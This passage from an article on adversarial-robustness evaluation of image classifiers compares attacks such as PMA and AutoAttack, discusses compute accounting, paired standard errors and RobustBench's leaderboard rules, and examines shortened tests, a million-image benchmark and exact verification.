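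| PGD, margin loss | 100 | 68.22 |
| PGD, loss alternation | 100 | 67.46 |
| PMA | 100 | 67.32 |
| PMA and targeted APGD | 1,000 | 67.20 |
| PMA and 13 others | 2,200 | 67.24 |
| All 17 attacks | 4,100 | 67.20 |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus up to 5,000 queries | 67.31 |

An evaluator can plot these results with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and robust accuracy on the vertical axis. The best attack for a given amount of compute is the lowest point at or to the left of that amount. Choosing a better loss at 100 steps lowers robust accuracy by three points. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by only another 0.12 points, and the next 3,100 steps break no additional images.

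The plot also shows poor combinations, such as the union of 14 attacks, which uses more than twice as many steps as the pair but breaks four fewer images. The union includes a targeted APGD attack with the probability margin loss but lacks the DLR version, which was more useful in combination on this classifier.

When each attack in a union skips the images that earlier attacks broke, the number of steps per image overstates the computation needed. This classifier labels 9,244 of the 10,000 test images correctly. PMA needs at most 0.9 million gradient steps for them, and targeted APGD then needs at most 6.1 million for the 6,732 images that remain, or 7.0 million in total. By the same calculation, AutoAttack needs about 13.3 million gradient steps, plus 34 million queries for Square Attack. A query needs no backward pass. If it takes a third as much computation as a gradient step, PMA and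 targeted APGD together take 28% of AutoAttack's computation. Xie and colleagues report that the pair took 25% of AutoAttack's running time.

A fair comparison also has to fix how each attack divides its steps into runs. Xie and colleagues gave PMA 100 steps in total and split them into one, two or five runs. On all six models they tested, the single run was the strongest and the five short runs were the weakest, trailing it by 0.23 to 0.46 points. If a paper gives its own attack one run of 100 steps and a rival five runs of 20, both get the same total number of steps, but the split may still handicap the rival.

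### How much PMA's ensembles add

Xie and colleagues recommend pairing PMA with targeted APGD, a combination they call PMA+. It was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 of their models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, their full set of 17 attacks lowers robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.28 points compared with PMA alone. On the tenth, which mixes an ordinary classifier with a robust one, it lowers it by 1.36 points, from 68.43% to 67.07%. (The published text says that 17 attacks and a single attack differ by less than one point. The table supports this only for the comparison with AutoAttack, where the largest difference is 0.99.)

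The text also describes adding the most helpful remaining attack at each step, but the published table uses the same order for every model. Some attacks that complement the others well therefore come near the end, so the union appears to improve more slowly than it could.

### What a few images can show

On a test set of 10,000 images, a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image. PMA+ fooled each CIFAR model on 2 to 15 more images than AutoAttack did. Whether a difference this small matters depends on what the measurement is used for.

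For the test set itself, they are conclusive, because every additional success is real. Chance comes in when the evaluator wants to generalise to other images of the same kind. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $N$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is about 0.5 points for $p = 57\%$ and $N = 10{,}000$. Another random sample of the same size could easily give 56.5% or 57.5%.

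Most of this error cancels when two attacks run on the same classifier and images, because a sample of easy images raises both success rates. The difference between the rates depends only on the images that exactly one attack breaks. If attack $A$ alone breaks $b$ of the $N$ images and attack $B$ alone breaks $c$, then $A$'s success rate minus $B$'s is $(b-c)/N$. The standard error of this difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}/N$ when the difference is small.

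In the published figures for the WideResNet-28-10, PMA broke 91 images that PGD with the margin loss missed, and PGD broke one that PMA missed. The difference is 90 images, or 0.90 points, with a paired standard error of about 0.10 points. An evaluator who treated the two results as independent would get a standard error of 0.66 points and conclude that the difference might be luck.

Comparing two classifiers is harder because they may succeed on different images, so less of the sampling error cancels. Suppose one classifies 61 more images correctly under attack than the other. If their results differ on 400 images, the standard error is 20 images and the lead is fairly secure. If they differ on 1,600, the standard error is 40 images and the lead could well disappear on a new test set. A leaderboard that lists only totals doesn't distinguish these cases.

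Randomness in an attack also adds some variation. Two tables in the PMA study give this classifier's accuracy under PMA as 67.32% and 67.33%, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points between two attacks doesn't show that one is better.

### How RobustBench evaluates models now

RobustBench runs the full AutoAttack on each new entry. According to a May 2026 copy of the project's description, Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it gives the same output each time and it doesn't run an optimisation loop to classify an image. They argue that defences without these properties often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They also accept models with provable guarantees.

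Croce and colleagues want the leaderboard to show the best known robust accuracy for each model, meaning the lowest that any valid attack has produced, even if AutoAttack's own result is higher. They invite attacks designed for particular defences, above all where AutoAttack flags its result as possibly too high. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an earlier copy of the leaderboard with separate columns for AutoAttack's figure, the best known figure and this warning. In the 2020 leaderboard, Croce and colleagues listed the top model at 65.87%, the figure from its own paper, because it was lower than AutoAttack's 65.88% by one image.

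These are the leading downloadable CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in the copy from May 2026:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson2024Adversarial, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Amini2024MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60 | 73.10 |
| Bartoldson2024Adversarial, WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 |
| Peng2023Robust, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Wang2023Better, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

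The best robust accuracy in this list has risen by almost eight points since 2020, far too much to be sampling error, but the newest entries date from 2024. The top two $\ell_\infty$ models are 61 images apart, so it is uncertain which would do better on new images. For $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, the leading model has a robust accuracy of 84.97%.

Some uses of these figures need less precision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares 18 networks whose robust accuracies range from 0% to more than 70%. It finds that the set of images a network confidently assigns to each class has a lower dimension in more robust networks. An error of half a percentage point in one network's robust accuracy would hardly affect that trend.

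### Shortened tests

A full evaluation of a large classifier takes a lot of computation, so some recent papers shorten it. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and only APGD and Square Attack. Wang reports that the results are about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench, and explains that some borderline images are still classified correctly after a shorter attack.

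The choice of images may affect measured robustness as much as the number of steps. With 2,500 images, a robust accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 0.9 points. On the four CIFAR-10 models, Wang's figures are between 0.0 and 0.6 points above RobustBench's. But on one CIFAR-100 model, the shortened test gave 38.6%, while Xie and colleagues measured 39.20% with AutoAttack. A weaker attack can't give a lower robust accuracy than a stronger one on the same images, so at least this difference probably comes from the sample.

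RobustBench's tutorial has a more extreme example, in which two quick APGD runs on the first 50 test images leave 52% accuracy on a model whose official figure is 59.53%. The quick test is weaker than AutoAttack, but it gives a lower result because those 50 images happen to be hard. With 50 images, the standard error is about seven points.

Wang argues that the shortened test still compares models fairly because all of them face the same settings. This holds only if shortening the attack weakens it by about the same amount on each model, and Wang's own defence makes that doubtful. It replaces the last layer of a trained classifier with one that measures distances to class averages. Some of these averages depend on the other images in the batch and on the labels the original classifier gives them, so a small change to an image can abruptly shift the averages.

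Ordinary gradients are unreliable on such a defence, so Wang attacks two substitutes, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the defence, and tests the resulting images on the real defence. Wang then runs Square Attack directly on the real defence. The new layer appears to add 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points of robustness, and the smallest gain is ten images out of 2,500. Even the larger gains would be more convincing if tested with the full number of steps, because an attack through substitutes may need more steps than a direct attack on the original classifier.

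*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a still shorter test on a small classifier of clothing images, with three runs of 20-step PGD, or 60 gradient steps per image. Durgule considers 20 steps enough because the loss had levelled off by then. But cross-entropy can level off while the label is still correct, so the plateau doesn't rule out a stronger attack. The paper's main comparison, between robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, would hold even if those figures were off by a few points. Durgule recommends AutoAttack for future work.

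A shortened test is most useful while a defence is under development. For a published robustness figure, an evaluator could run the full attack on a few models, using the same images, and report how much the shortened attack missed on each model.

### A million images

Xie and colleagues developed PMA partly to make much larger tests practical. They built a test set called CC1M from Conceptual Captions, which contains about three million captioned web images. They removed broken links and meaningless icons, then used a statistical measure of how unusual each image is to keep the million most typical ones.

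The study measures relative robustness, the share of images for which the attack fails to change the classifier's original prediction. If the classifier classifies a picture of a bridge as a "pier" both before and under attack, the image counts as robust. Standard robust accuracy isn't defined for these images because they have no ImageNet labels.

The top five ImageNet models on RobustBench all had a relative robustness above 59% on the ImageNet test images under PMA. On CC1M it fell below 19%, and their ranking changed. The choice of attack also mattered more on CC1M, where PMA gave results 3.56 to 11.86 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy.

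Xie and colleagues describe this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation, but their supplementary results point to another cause. They also tested the five models on a random sample of 10,000 CC1M images, with these results in per cent:

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 20.66 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| Mixing | 29.46 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.26 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
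| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 22.76 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 22.24 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

Measured robustness falls just as far on the small sample as on the whole collection, so the cause must be the kind of image, not the number of images. Many web pictures probably show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes clearly, so the classifier favors its top class only narrowly and an attack can easily change the answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two collections. They added a test on CLIP, which matches images with captions and so doesn't depend on the ImageNet classes, and PMA was again the strongest attack.

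The million images make the measurement more precise. At a relative robustness of 17%, the standard error is about 0.4 points with 10,000 images and 0.04 with a million. Under AutoAttack, four of the five models in the table are within half a point of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably with 10,000 images but not with a million.

AutoAttack was too slow for the full set. On Swin-B, eight 100-step attacks took between 688 and 878 seconds each, and AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds. If these times are for the 10,000 images, a million images would take about 20 hours with PMA and 26 days with AutoAttack for this one model. AutoAttack took 31 times as long as PMA, which is surprising because it can skip its later stages for images it has already broken, and here it breaks more than four in five. A more efficient run might have narrowed the gap considerably.

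### The gap to exact verification

All these comparisons are between attacks, so they can't show how many adversarial examples every attack missed. That requires a method that can determine whether each image has an adversarial example. Such a method exists for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear. A solver can then find the exact largest margin for each on-off pattern and compare the results.

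Take a network with two ReLUs and one adjustable number $d$ between −1 and 1, whose margin is

$$M(d) = -0.3 + 0.2\max(0,\, d) + 0.5\max(0,\, -d-0.2).$$

The ReLUs divide the range into three parts. For $d$ above 0, the margin reaches at most −0.1. Between −0.2 and 0 it is always −0.3, and below −0.2 it rises to +0.1 at $d = -1$. Checking all three parts therefore proves that an adversarial example exists. PGD finds the example only if its starting point is below −0.2, which happens in 40% of random starts. If the last coefficient were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the margin at $d = -1$ would be −0.06. The same three checks would then prove that the image is robust, which failed attacks cannot prove, however many are run.

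The random linear classifiers of Gowal and colleagues are also simple enough to solve exactly, and PGD with two restarts failed in about 4% of the three-class cases. For a trained network, the closest comparison is the certified MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's study, where AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points, or 64 images. Some or all of these images may be robust even though they aren't certified, so the true error could be smaller or even zero.

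Exact methods don't scale to the classifiers on the leaderboards. If the allowed changes leave 100 ReLUs undecided, there are up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, on/off patterns. Solvers can rule out many patterns together, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, and large networks have far more than 100. Certificates that take less computation usually leave too wide a gap on networks that weren't trained for them. An evaluator also can't safely assume that the small gap on the MNIST network holds for these classifiers, because networks that are easy to certify may also be easy to attack well.

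Using the agreement between two attacks to estimate the number of vulnerable images can give too low a total, because both attacks find the same easy images and miss the same hard ones. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. On the WideResNet-28-10, PGD with the margin loss broke 2,422 images, and PMA broke all but one of them. If the two attacks were independent samples, the same method would estimate 2,513 vulnerable images in total, nearly all of them found by PMA. The 17 attacks together broke 2,524.

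### Choosing the combination on the test models

An evaluator who tries many combinations and reports the best will partly select for luck. Xie and colleagues tried 16 partners for PMA on ten CIFAR-10 models, then compared the winning pair with AutoAttack on the same ten models. This comparison is open to objection because AutoAttack's components were fixed in advance, while the pair was chosen with knowledge of the results.

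PMA+ also beat AutoAttack on all eight CIFAR-100 models and all eleven ImageNet models, none of which were used to choose the partner, so selection is unlikely to explain most of its advantage. That advantage averaged 0.076 points on CIFAR-10, 0.049 on CIFAR-100 and 0.058 on ImageNet. The slightly larger CIFAR-10 figure is consistent with a small selection effect, although the data sets also differ in other ways.

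The objection carries more weight for small differences between single attacks. Xie and colleagues set PMA's first stage to 25 steps because that worked best of the five lengths they tested on six of the models in their comparison. They also used 25 steps for margin decomposition, the attack PMA builds on, although Ma and colleagues had recommended 20. With 25 steps, PMA reduces the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 71.10%, compared with 71.14% for margin decomposition. With 20 steps, PMA also leaves 71.14%, so its advantage on that model disappears.

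The robust accuracies remain valid no matter how the evaluator found the combination of losses. But to claim that one attack is better than another, the evaluator should give both attacks the same amount of tuning, choose their settings on some models, and report the comparison on the rest.

### Defences built around a fixed suite

Developers can also adjust a defence until it does well under a fixed suite such as AutoAttack. Even without intending to deceive anyone, they may keep a version whose weaknesses the suite's four attacks happen to miss. The error can be large. The dummy-class defence's robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA. Croce and colleagues give such "overadaptation" to the suite as their reason for inviting outside attacks.

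RobustBench's three entry requirements exclude some defences for which AutoAttack would give misleading results, but the dummy-class defence seems to meet them all. Its gradients are nonzero, its output is deterministic and it runs no optimisation loop. The problem is its rule for what counts as an error, which the requirements don't cover.

One alternative to a fixed suite is to have each developer design an attack for their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke the 13 defences in their study using known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Such results are also hard to compare without a common test.

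A fixed suite and outside attacks therefore complement each other, but a leaderboard figure is corrected only if someone runs a stronger attack and the leaderboard includes the result. The mixed classifier that lost 1.36 points to the 17 attacks was still eighth in RobustBench's list in May 2026, at AutoAttack's figure of 68.06%. At 67.07% it would have been tenth, even with the two models below it also evaluated against the 17 attacks.
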